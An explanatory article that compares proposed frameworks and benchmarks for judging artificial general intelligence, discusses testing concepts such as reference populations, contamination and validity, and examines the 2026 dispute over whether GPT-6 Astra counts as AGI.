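# What AGI Evaluation Frameworks Have in Common, and How to Design Future AGI Tests

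## What an AGI evaluation framework is, and which ones exist

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the same breadth of ability as people. It would be able to play chess, write letters, do accounts, plan a journey and learn an unfamiliar job, whereas a chess program can only play chess. An AGI evaluation framework is a definition of AGI and a way to judge how close a system comes to it. Companies, academic groups and one intergovernmental organisation have proposed frameworks, but they disagree on what the term "AGI" covers.

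*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for people in almost any phase of an operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book, published in 2007, instead emphasized that AGI systems would have some self-understanding and self-control, and could learn to solve problems that nobody had prepared them for. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term became popular as a reaction to projects such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, because some researchers felt that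 the field had lost sight of broadly capable machines.

Whether a model counts as AGI depends on the definition. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that that year's language models, including GPT-4, were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, placed the same generation of models at level 1 on a scale from 0 to 5. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, later scored GPT-4 at 27%, where 100% means AGI. Some psychologists reject the idea of AGI itself. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different abilities can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. If she is right, there is no general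 intelligence for a single AGI score to measure, though the separate abilities might still be worth testing.

### Definition, framework, benchmark and test

People use the phrase "a test for AGI" for four different things. One is a definition, which only gives the term's meaning. For example, OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nobody could run an evaluation from that sentence alone, because it doesn't specify which jobs make up "most" of the work or which humans the system has to beat.

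A framework adds a scheme for judging systems, and it need not include any test questions. Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues, rates systems on performance, which is how well a system does on a task relative to people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. An evaluator can use these two dimensions to place a system in a grid and compare it with others.

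Those questions belong to a benchmark, a set of test items with a scoring rule. One example is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet (2019) introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids (3.3 on average), and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker works out the rule and has three attempts to apply it to a new grid. Only an exactly correct grid counts, and the score is the fraction of tasks solved.

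A single test is narrower still, because it consists of one task that a machine passes or fails. In the coffee test, which people often attribute to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

An AGI evaluation framework tries to define AGI in a way that can be measured but doesn't depend on a particular test, so the definition stays the same when the test items change. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring instead wrote that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) argues against defining intelligence by a test, using an example from mathematics. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of statistical checks, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passes them all, and it would count as random. Defining AGI as "a high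 score on benchmark X" has the same weakness, since developers can build a system for benchmark X. Chollet argues that a definition must also provide a way to measure, or it cannot guide research.

### The main proposals

The oldest proposals are single tests. In Alan Turing's imitation game (1950), a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Chollet points out that Turing meant it largely as a device in a philosophical argument, and objects that as a test it relies on judges who have no clear standard of their own. Morris and colleagues add that in practice it often shows how easily people are fooled, and that modern language models pass some versions of it. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test, which holds that a machine of human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people are paid to do. Mustafa Suleyman,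 a co-founder of DeepMind, later suggested giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. Such tests are vivid and close to things people care about, but failing one is more informative than passing it. For example, failing to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen shows that a machine lacks an ability most adults have, but a machine that succeeds may be able to do little else.

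Legg and Hutter went to the opposite extreme and covered every task at once. They boiled dozens of definitions from psychology and AI down to one sentence, that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. Deep Blue would score very low, below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because the learner collects a little reward in almost every environment and Deep Blue collects it only in chess. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure free of human bias, but no algorithm can compute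 K, and they say they offer a definition, not a practical test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to make the measure practical and still found the step from the formula to a usable test "not straightforward".

In 2019, Chollet, then at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than its skill at particular tasks. High skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, he argues, because developers can "buy" skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He built ARC to test for intelligence with puzzles that neither the system nor its developers have seen. ARC has since become a series called ARC-AGI. Its third version, released in March 2026, replaces the static grids with interactive environments.

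OpenAI's charter defines AGI to serve the company's mission, not to measure progress. In July 2024 OpenAI added a five-level internal scale, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Bloomberg reported it on 11 July, according to Goldman's *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels, each with a description of a few words and no tasks or pass marks. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles chief executive Sam Altman published in 2026 give AGI less weight than the charter did, although OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* still describes the mission in terms of AGI.

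Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, published Levels of AGI in 2023 to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and tracking progress. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and tests, drew six principles from them, and treated AGI as a series of stages, whereas most of their predecessors had treated it as a single endpoint. In the September 2025 revision, the fourth level is named "Exceptional" instead of "Virtuoso".

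The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The indicators describe AI on nine scales of human ability, including language, problem solving and handling objects, with five levels on each. They are intended for policymakers who need to know what AI can do in schools and workplaces.

In October 2025, more than thirty authors led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published *A Definition of AGI* to stop the criteria for AGI from shifting each time AI mastered another skill. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It tests ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability counts for a tenth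 of the total score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories.

DeepMind published its second framework in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues, again including Legg and Morris, judged that earlier efforts covered too little of human cognition and compared systems too loosely with people. They divide cognition into ten faculties, which are broad mental abilities such as memory and reasoning. For each faculty, they propose testing the system on many tasks, giving the same tasks to a large sample of people, and charting where the system falls in the human range.

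### Which of them contain test items

| Proposal | What it consists of | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game, coffee test, employment test | A task, or a kind of task, to pass | The task itself |
| Universal intelligence | A formula | None |
| Chollet's measure and the first ARC | A formal definition and a benchmark | 1,000 grid tasks, 200 of them private |
| OpenAI's charter and five levels | A definition and a named scale | None |
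| Levels of AGI | Two dimensions, with advice for a future benchmark | None |
| OECD AI Capability Indicators | Nine scales with described levels | None of their own; the ratings draw on existing benchmarks and expert judgement |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten abilities with weights and task descriptions | Sample questions, but no dataset |
| DeepMind's cognitive framework | Ten faculties and a testing procedure | None in the framework |

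The gaps have different causes. Morris and colleagues decided against proposing a benchmark because they thought the job too complex for one team and wanted other organisations and disciplines to take part. Hendrycks and colleagues present the lack of a dataset as a strength because anyone can check the tasks by hand and use the best evaluations available at the time, so the definition does not depend on a fixed set of questions that could become outdated. However, two assessors who choose different questions for the same ability may arrive at different scores. Burnell and colleagues looked for existing benchmarks to fill their scheme and found large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking). They are now building new evaluations with academic partners.

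### Basic ideas from testing

A score for human-level ability can be interpreted only if the evaluator specifies which people the system is compared with. These people are the *reference population*, and their scores on the same items are the *human baseline*. Early intelligence tests raised the same problem. Alfred Binet's 1905 test rated French children against others of their age, and Lewis Terman had to revise it for use in the United States because the French norms did not fit American children. AI evaluators have a wider choice of reference populations. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the skill being tested, so for English writing they include only people fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The same performance could be average compared with the first group and excellent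 compared with the second.

*Held-out items* are test questions that the evaluator keeps private so that no system can have trained on them. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and that text may well include a public test and its answers. Testers call this *contamination*. Mitchell points out that a high mark on a school or professional exam, such as the bar exam, does not distinguish a machine that reasons flexibly from one that repeats its training data.

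*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet during the test, a high score reflects its skill at searching rather than its memory.

*Ecological validity* is the degree to which test tasks resemble tasks that people value in real life, whether that value is economic, social or artistic. It can conflict with construct validity. Repeating a list of digits isolates short-term memory well but resembles almost no task that people value. Organising a conference is real work, but a failure might come from poor planning, poor memory or a misread email. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues treat tests of single faculties and trials of whole workflows as complementary. The faculty tests help explain failures, and the trials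 help people decide whether to deploy a system.

A test also has to be *reliable*, meaning that repeating it gives about the same result. When people take the same test twice, the usual worry is that practice will raise their second score. A language model can give very different answers to the same task from one run to the next, so a single run is weak evidence, especially on tasks with many steps.

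### What a framework has to specify

Anyone who wants a verdict from a framework has to settle six matters.

1. Which tasks stand for general ability. No list can hold everything that a general system might do, so the evaluator has to choose a sample and defend it.
2. Which people the system has to match, and how to measure them under the same conditions.
3. Whether AGI is one threshold or a series of levels, and where the boundaries lie.
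4. How to find out whether the system can learn something new, as opposed to using what it learned in training.
5. How to combine the results. The psychologist David Wechsler wanted intelligence tests to give both an overall score and a profile of strengths and weaknesses, and AI frameworks face the same choice.
6. Under what conditions the test runs. This covers the secrecy of the items and also the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Burnell and colleagues compare the effect of a harness to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator.

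A framework can settle all six and still measure the wrong thing. Chollet therefore asks benchmark designers to establish how closely success on the benchmark correlates with success on a range of real-world tasks. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet done this for the ten faculties in DeepMind's cognitive framework.

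## What the frameworks have in common

Most AGI frameworks compare what a system can do across a range of tasks with what people can do. They differ on whether an AGI must also learn new skills, handle objects or work without supervision. The table compares ten proposals on eight properties. "No" means a system can qualify without the property, and "unsaid" means the text sets no condition on it.

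| Framework | What it judges | Breadth required | Human comparison | Form of result | Learning | Physical tasks | Autonomy | Real deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Capability | Conversation on any topic | A judge cannot tell it from a person | Pass or fail | Unsaid | No | Unsaid | No |
| Employment test | Capability | The jobs people are paid to do | People in those jobs | Share of jobs | Unsaid | Yes, in many jobs | Unsaid | No |
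| Universal intelligence | Capability | All computable environments | None | Continuous score | Implied | No | Implied | No |
| Chollet's measure and ARC | Efficiency at gaining skills | A stated range of tasks | Tasks rely only on knowledge that people share | Continuous score | Yes | No | Unsaid | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Capability | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans; which humans is unsaid | One threshold | Unsaid | Unsaid | Yes | Unsaid |
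| OpenAI's five levels | Capability | Unsaid | Human-level problem solving at level 2 | Five levels | Unsaid | Unsaid | Yes, from the agent level up | Unsaid |
| Levels of AGI | Capability | Most cognitive tasks | Percentiles of skilled adults | Levels 0 to 5 | Yes | No | No; it has its own scale | No |
| OECD AI Capability Indicators | Capability | Nine areas of ability | Human ability in each area | Five levels per area | Yes, in one area | Yes, in some areas | No separate requirement | No |
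| *A Definition of AGI* | Capability | Ten abilities | A well-educated adult | 0 to 100% | Yes | No | Unsaid | No |
| DeepMind's cognitive framework | Capability | Ten faculties | Adults with at least upper secondary education | Profile | Yes | No | Unsaid | No |

Almost every proposal requires a broad range of tasks or topics, and all except universal intelligence compare the system with people in some way. None explicitly requires a system to be in use before it can qualify, although OpenAI's two texts leave the point open. Nine of the ten judge capability alone, while Chollet's measure also takes into account the built-in knowledge and training behind a skill.

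Most of the ten frameworks grade their results, and only the imitation game and OpenAI's charter have a single pass mark. Six require or imply learning, including all four that DeepMind, the OECD and Hendrycks's group have published since 2023. The employment test does not require learning, so a machine that could do every existing job but never learn a new one would pass it.

The frameworks disagree most about physical work and autonomy. The employment test includes the work of cooks and builders, and the OECD rates how well machines handle objects, but most of the other frameworks leave out physical tasks. OpenAI's charter does not specify whether "economically valuable work" includes manual work. Morris and colleagues infer that it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, but this is weak evidence because OpenAI wrote the charter three years earlier.

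OpenAI's charter also makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI. In Levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues instead put autonomy on a separate scale, from a person doing everything by hand to an AI acting alone, because designers can choose to give a capable system little freedom. For example, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, a driving school may still want one that can't. Suppose a system outperformed people at most kinds of work but waited for a person to approve each step. It would not meet the charter's definition, but it could reach one of the top levels in Levels of AGI.

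### From nine definitions to six principles

Levels of AGI is based on six principles, which Morris and colleagues derived by identifying the strengths and omissions of nine existing definitions.

The first principle is to judge a system by its capabilities rather than its inner processes, so a system could be AGI without being conscious. The philosopher John Searle used the term "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious, so evaluators can't use consciousness as a test. Gubrud's 1997 definition compares AI systems with the human brain, but modern language models do well without learning the way people do, which suggests that a machine need not resemble a brain. Morris and colleagues agree with Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do, which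 is easier to measure.

The second principle, to require both generality and performance, is a response to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that the language models of 2023 were already AGI. They pointed out that these models could work in several languages, handle images as well as text, and learn some tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues accept that this is real breadth, but object that a model that can write code and do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet good enough at those tasks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, had included both requirements in his own definition, which requires flexible and general intelligence with human-like "resourcefulness and reliability".

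The third principle is to require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Murray Shanahan, another AI researcher, described it as AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. Morris and colleagues conclude that an AGI must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help, and that physical skills make it more general but are not essential. They leave out physical skills partly because robotics lags behind other kinds of AI. That lag is a fact about the technology rather than about intelligence, and they concede that a machine may need a body to learn some cognitive tasks.

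The fourth principle, potential over deployment, addresses a problem Morris and colleagues see in OpenAI's charter. The charter uses economic value as a measure, but a system produces economic value only when someone uses it, and a law or a safety concern could keep a capable system out of every workplace. They therefore count a system as AGI once it has demonstrated the required abilities.

Ecological validity, the fifth principle, means testing on tasks that people value. Suleyman's money-making challenge qualifies because it takes many steps in the real world. Marcus's five proposed tasks, which include understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, also qualify. But Suleyman's test rewards only profit, and Morris and colleagues worry that a system pursuing profit alone could behave harmfully. They also count artistic and social value, which OpenAI's charter covers only when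 someone pays for it.

The sixth principle is to describe a path to AGI instead of a single endpoint. Morris and colleagues borrowed this idea from the standard levels of driving automation, which gave regulators and carmakers a shared vocabulary. They use their levels to compare rival definitions on one scale, placing Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at level 1, those of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman at level 2, and OpenAI's charter at level 4. Two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may then agree about what a model can do and disagree only about which level should be called AGI.

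The six principles are partly recommendations, not just a summary of what the nine definitions share. Only Shanahan's and Marcus's definitions clearly require learning new skills, and the idea of levels came from outside the nine. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the principles as properties they feel make for a clear, usable definition.

### How later frameworks treat the principles

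The principles that have held up best are to measure both generality and performance and to track progress along a path to AGI. The OECD's levels, the percentage in *A Definition of AGI* and the profile in DeepMind's cognitive framework all record how well a system does in several areas, and all can show partial progress. In *How Far Are We From AGI*, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2024) say the six principles inspired their own scale, whose three levels are Embryonic, Superhuman and Ultimate AGI.

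Feng and colleagues nevertheless depart from some of the principles. They make autonomy part of the scale, since their second level begins when AI can fully replace people in real-world tasks without human intervention. At the third level, a system improves itself without human help, and they suggest it might show empathy and even a spark of self-consciousness. Self-consciousness is the kind of inner process that Morris and colleagues wanted to exclude, because no evaluator knows how to test for it.

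Even in frameworks that use the capability principle, testers have to control how a system reaches its answers when they test separate mental abilities. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a memory test that a system could pass by searching the internet. The principle works well for defining AGI, since it excludes consciousness and likeness to a brain from the definition, but it is less useful for designing a test of one ability.

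Later frameworks differ on whether to include physical and metacognitive tasks. The OECD includes physical abilities because many jobs involve handling things. Metacognition is one of the ten faculties in DeepMind's cognitive framework, but it is not one of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. A system that never knew when to ask for help could therefore, in principle, score highly under *A Definition of AGI*.

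The frameworks have been weakest on ecological validity. *A Definition of AGI* relies largely on tests of separate abilities modelled on human psychology, and Morris and colleagues had warned that many such tests may lack ecological and construct validity when people apply them to machines. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in game-like worlds, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists exploring, modelling the world, setting goals, and planning as the skills these worlds are meant to test. People need all four in daily life, but rarely in small worlds with fixed rules.

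This principle is also hard to reconcile with the principle of judging potential over deployment. Morris and colleagues give the example of DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022. They rate it as "Expert" because it draws better than most people. In ordinary use it may only be "Competent", because most people cannot write the prompts that produce its best work. They conclude that a good benchmark should approximate performance in actual use. However, a system's potential is what it can do under ideal conditions. An evaluator could report results for both expert prompters and ordinary users, and say which the rating is based on.

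### What makes a good test

Three other papers start from the test rather than from the definition of AGI. *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (McPherson, 2021) evaluates two kinds of proposal against twelve criteria that Legg and Hutter had used. The first kind is a test that a machine passes or fails. The Lovelace Test, for example, requires a machine to create things that its makers cannot explain, and the Piaget-MacGyver Room requires it to pass any test that someone can build from a known set of ingredients. The second kind consists of two benchmarks, ARC and a collection of mathematics problems for primary school children.

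McPherson rates the benchmarks above pass-or-fail tasks on every criterion. A pass-or-fail task doesn't measure gradual improvement, which makes systems of similar ability hard to compare. It also depends on human judges, who cost money and may disagree. A benchmark produces a number, can run automatically and can contain problems that neither the system nor its developers have seen. McPherson also values formality, meaning that the tasks and scoring have a precise mathematical description, and universality, meaning that the tasks aren't limited to ones that interest people.

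McPherson's comparison is uneven, though, because he judges the single tasks as their inventors described them but judges benchmarks largely by what a well-made one could achieve. He also groups Nilsson's employment test with the pass-or-fail tasks, even though he describes its result as the percentage of jobs that machines can do. His argument is stronger as a criticism of tests like the coffee test than as evidence that any existing benchmark measures general intelligence.

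Feng and colleagues say an evaluation should be comprehensive, fair and efficient. A comprehensive evaluation includes many kinds of task and tests the system on unfamiliar ones. A fair one avoids bias towards any area of knowledge, changes its items over time, and is open enough for others to repeat. An efficient one runs with little human help and gives stable results from few trials. They admit that these goals are hard to meet together. For instance, openness can conflict with keeping items secret, so they recommend a balance between public and hidden items. They also foresee a problem with checking answers when AI surpasses people. If a system proves a theorem that no mathematician has managed to prove, only a few experts may be able to check the proof.

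In 2016, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, made change over time the main subject of evaluation. They point out that a general system has to deal with tasks its designers did not foresee, yet most tests take one measurement at one moment. They would measure four things:

- **Performance**, including the time, energy and knowledge the system needs, as well as how often it is right.
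- **Adaptivity**, which covers how fast the system learns, whether it keeps old skills, and whether learning one task helps with another.
- **Robustness**, or how well the system copes with noise, distractions, unfamiliar conditions and faults in its own parts.
- **Understanding**, which they assess by whether the system can predict something, explain it, make plans that involve it, and recreate it.

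Their measure of transfer between tasks shows what such a test involves. In slightly simplified notation, P(Y, A, K) is the performance of system A on task Y when it has knowledge K. An evaluator gives A a fixed amount of training time and compares two cases:

P(Y, A, K after training on X and then Y) and P(Y, A, K after training on Y alone)

If the first figure is higher, time spent on X helped the system learn Y, even though it left less time for Y. If it is lower, the time would have been better spent on Y. To make this comparison, an evaluator must be able to train the system twice from the same starting point, which outsiders usually cannot do with a company's model.

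Several of these papers use the same words for different things. McPherson uses "dynamism" to mean that a system can learn and adapt while taking a test. Feng and colleagues use it to mean that the test items change, so that a system cannot succeed by having seen them before. They also use "autonomy" to mean that an evaluation should run with little human labour, whereas OpenAI's charter uses the word to describe the AI. Combining these lists into one checklist would therefore overstate how much they agree.

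Still, all three papers call for a wide range of tasks, including some the system has not met before, and for results that show degrees of ability. They differ over how far to standardise. McPherson imagines an online collection of benchmarks that developers could use to compare their systems almost instantly. Bieger and colleagues think it is futile to look for a single test or standard set of tests, because systems and the reasons for testing them vary too much. They want a theory of tasks that would let evaluators build new ones with a chosen difficulty and purpose. Morris and colleagues propose something close to this, a "living benchmark" that would include a procedure for creating and agreeing on new tasks.

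Whether to use human judges is harder to settle. Like Feng and colleagues, McPherson favours automatic scoring because it is cheaper and easier to repeat. Morris and colleagues expect an AGI benchmark to include open-ended tasks that may need qualitative assessment, since many tasks people value, such as writing a good story, have no single right answer. Restricting a test to what a computer can mark would make it more consistent but leave out much of what it is supposed to cover.

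### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The launch materials did not formally claim AGI. On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Huang has a commercial interest in the claim because OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and he was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre (The Next Web, 2026).

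Neither man gave a definition or a test. Brockman later wrote that the AGI era was beginning but left open whether it began with Astra, its predecessor or its successor, as Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once had terms that depended on reaching AGI. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected that agreement and was now more of a mission or a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026).

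Whether a model counts as AGI depends on the standard. Astra is AGI by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard because it covers so many topics and tasks. But GPT-4 met that standard in 2023, so Astra's meeting it doesn't support the claim that AGI arrived in September 2026.

OpenAI's charter sets a harder test. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides the charter's definition of AGI into breadth and autonomy, and finds Astra further along on autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, which tests whole workflows, Astra scored 41.4%. These figures show progress at paid work, but they don't establish that Astra outperforms people at most economically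 valuable work, because nobody knows what share of that work the tests represent.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research company Forrester, takes a more favourable view and accepts that AGI is here in an early form. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* says that Forrester's analysts based this on three criteria: learning, collaboration and building tools. The analysts also acknowledged that Astra's learning lasts for only one session, that its collaboration is unreliable, and that it needs close supervision. "Competent" is also the name of level 2 in Levels of AGI, but there it means performing at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and Forrester's three criteria do not establish that Astra does so.

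ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs ARC-AGI, declined to call Astra AGI despite its record scores on ARC-AGI-3, which were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved more of the model's reasoning. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS that the benchmark measures "a very specific part of AGI", namely fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency. He expects there will never be a single test for AGI, because the G stands for "general".

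#### The AGI Society's comparison

In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, published on 10 September 2026, the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, assessed Astra against many earlier proposals for testing AGI. These include Turing's imitation game, psychological tests, the coffee test and Levels of AGI, as well as tests of robotics, driving and scientific discovery. A table shows what each test evaluates and what evidence exists for Astra. The entries for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, for example, rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

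According to Diario TI, the society concluded that the published evidence does not yet support the claim that Astra is AGI. Its review separates direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, from estimates, and from abilities for which it found no comparable evidence. A missing result does not show that Astra lacks an ability, but it still counts against the claim, because anyone who claims that a system is general needs evidence across the whole range of abilities.

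The society also warns against crediting one model with another's achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped formalise and check it. Even if the proof is correct, it is better evidence about OpenAI's research than about whether Astra is AGI.

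#### The Marcus-Brundage test

Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks from a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage would win if a panel judged that AI systems could do eight of the ten by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage would give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

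The tasks are:

1. follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters
2. do the same with a new novel
3. write accurate short biographies
4. learn a new video game within minutes or hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
7. write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
8. write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar
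9. make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
10. turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that software can check

According to Business Today, Marcus judged that Astra met only one or two of these. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* had given a similar estimate for the AI of 2025, saying it could perhaps pass the reading task. On this test, Astra looks little closer to AGI than the previous year's models.

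Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks are a reasonable basis for a bet about how far AI will advance, but failing to reach the pass mark of eight does not show that a system lacks the general ability of an ordinary adult. Three of the tasks require prize-winning work, so a system that did the other seven would still have to produce at least one such work to pass, which very few people could do. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, meaning ability beyond that of any human, than of AGI. A reader commenting on Marcus and Brundage's post made the same point about the three prize-level tasks.

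Marcus chooses demanding tasks because high benchmark scores can mislead. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had already argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that earlier claims of AGI confuse benchmark performance with real-world flexibility. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* later reported a similar concern about Astra, citing independent researchers who attribute its record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. OpenAI itself cautions that its test results may differ from what people get in ChatGPT, where the instructions and tools are different.

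#### Where the standards diverge

Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that AGI involves a wide range of abilities and some comparison with people. They disagree about how well the system has to perform and which people it has to match. Forrester counts learning that lasts for one session, while *A Definition of AGI* also tests whether a system can store new long-term memories. Morris and colleagues leave open what share of tasks a system must pass, saying only that it will probably be very high but below 100%. Two evaluators could therefore apply the same framework to the same results and reach opposite verdicts.

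Huxiu draws a stronger conclusion from the disagreement, arguing that people would have stopped disagreeing if a model had truly crossed the threshold. This would be convincing if everyone used the same threshold. But one definition counts only breadth, while another test requires a prize-worthy book, film or discovery. A system can easily satisfy the first and fail the second, so as long as both are in use, people will go on arguing about it however capable it is.

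## Choosing tasks that can stand for general ability

Almost every AGI framework requires breadth, but no test can include every task. Designers also can't sample tasks at random, as a pollster samples voters from an electoral roll, because nobody has listed everything people can do. Anyone making such a list would have to decide whether writing a sonnet and writing a limerick count as one task or two. Designers therefore have to decide what their sample should represent before choosing any items. They have started from mental abilities, paid work, every environment a computer could run, or a few striking feats.

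### Mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* takes its ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of intelligence. The main evidence for the theory comes from factor analysis. Psychologists give many people many tests and look at which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, a common ability probably lies behind both. Factor analysis treats each test score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved abilities plus an error, and estimates the weights from the correlations between tests.

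CHC theory arranges the results of factor analysis in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities, such as induction, at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose it partly because most major intelligence tests already follow it, so evaluators can adapt existing tests. However, factor analysis can only find abilities on which people differ. If nearly all adults can do something equally well, such as telling a face from a teapot, their scores barely vary, so the correlations between tests don't reveal the ability.

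Burnell and colleagues based DeepMind's list of ten faculties on a wider range of evidence, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. Eight of the faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and holding back habitual responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several building blocks. The table matches the CHC-based domains with the faculties that cover similar abilities.

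| CHC-based domain | What it includes | Closest DeepMind faculties |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | Memory |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, comprehension, composition, English usage | Perception, generation |
| Mathematical ability | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | Reasoning, problem solving |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, adapting to feedback, working out what others believe | Reasoning, executive functions, problem solving, social cognition |
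| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | Executive functions |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new associations, stories and exact sequences | Learning, memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas fluently, recalling facts without inventing them | Memory |
| Visual processing | Understanding, reasoning about and generating images | Perception, problem solving |
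| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music, quality of voice | Perception, generation |
| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | None |

The lists differ most clearly on speed. Hendrycks and colleagues score it with ten kinds of timed task, from reading a passage to moving a mouse pointer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each earned three of the ten available percentage points. An equally slow system with full marks in the other nine domains would score 93%, so it would not be an AGI by their definition. Burnell and colleagues agree that speed matters, since a self-driving car has to spot a hazard in time, but they point out that it also depends on hardware and network connections. They recommend measuring speed across all the faculties rather than treating it as a separate faculty, so the same slow system could still have a strong cognitive profile.

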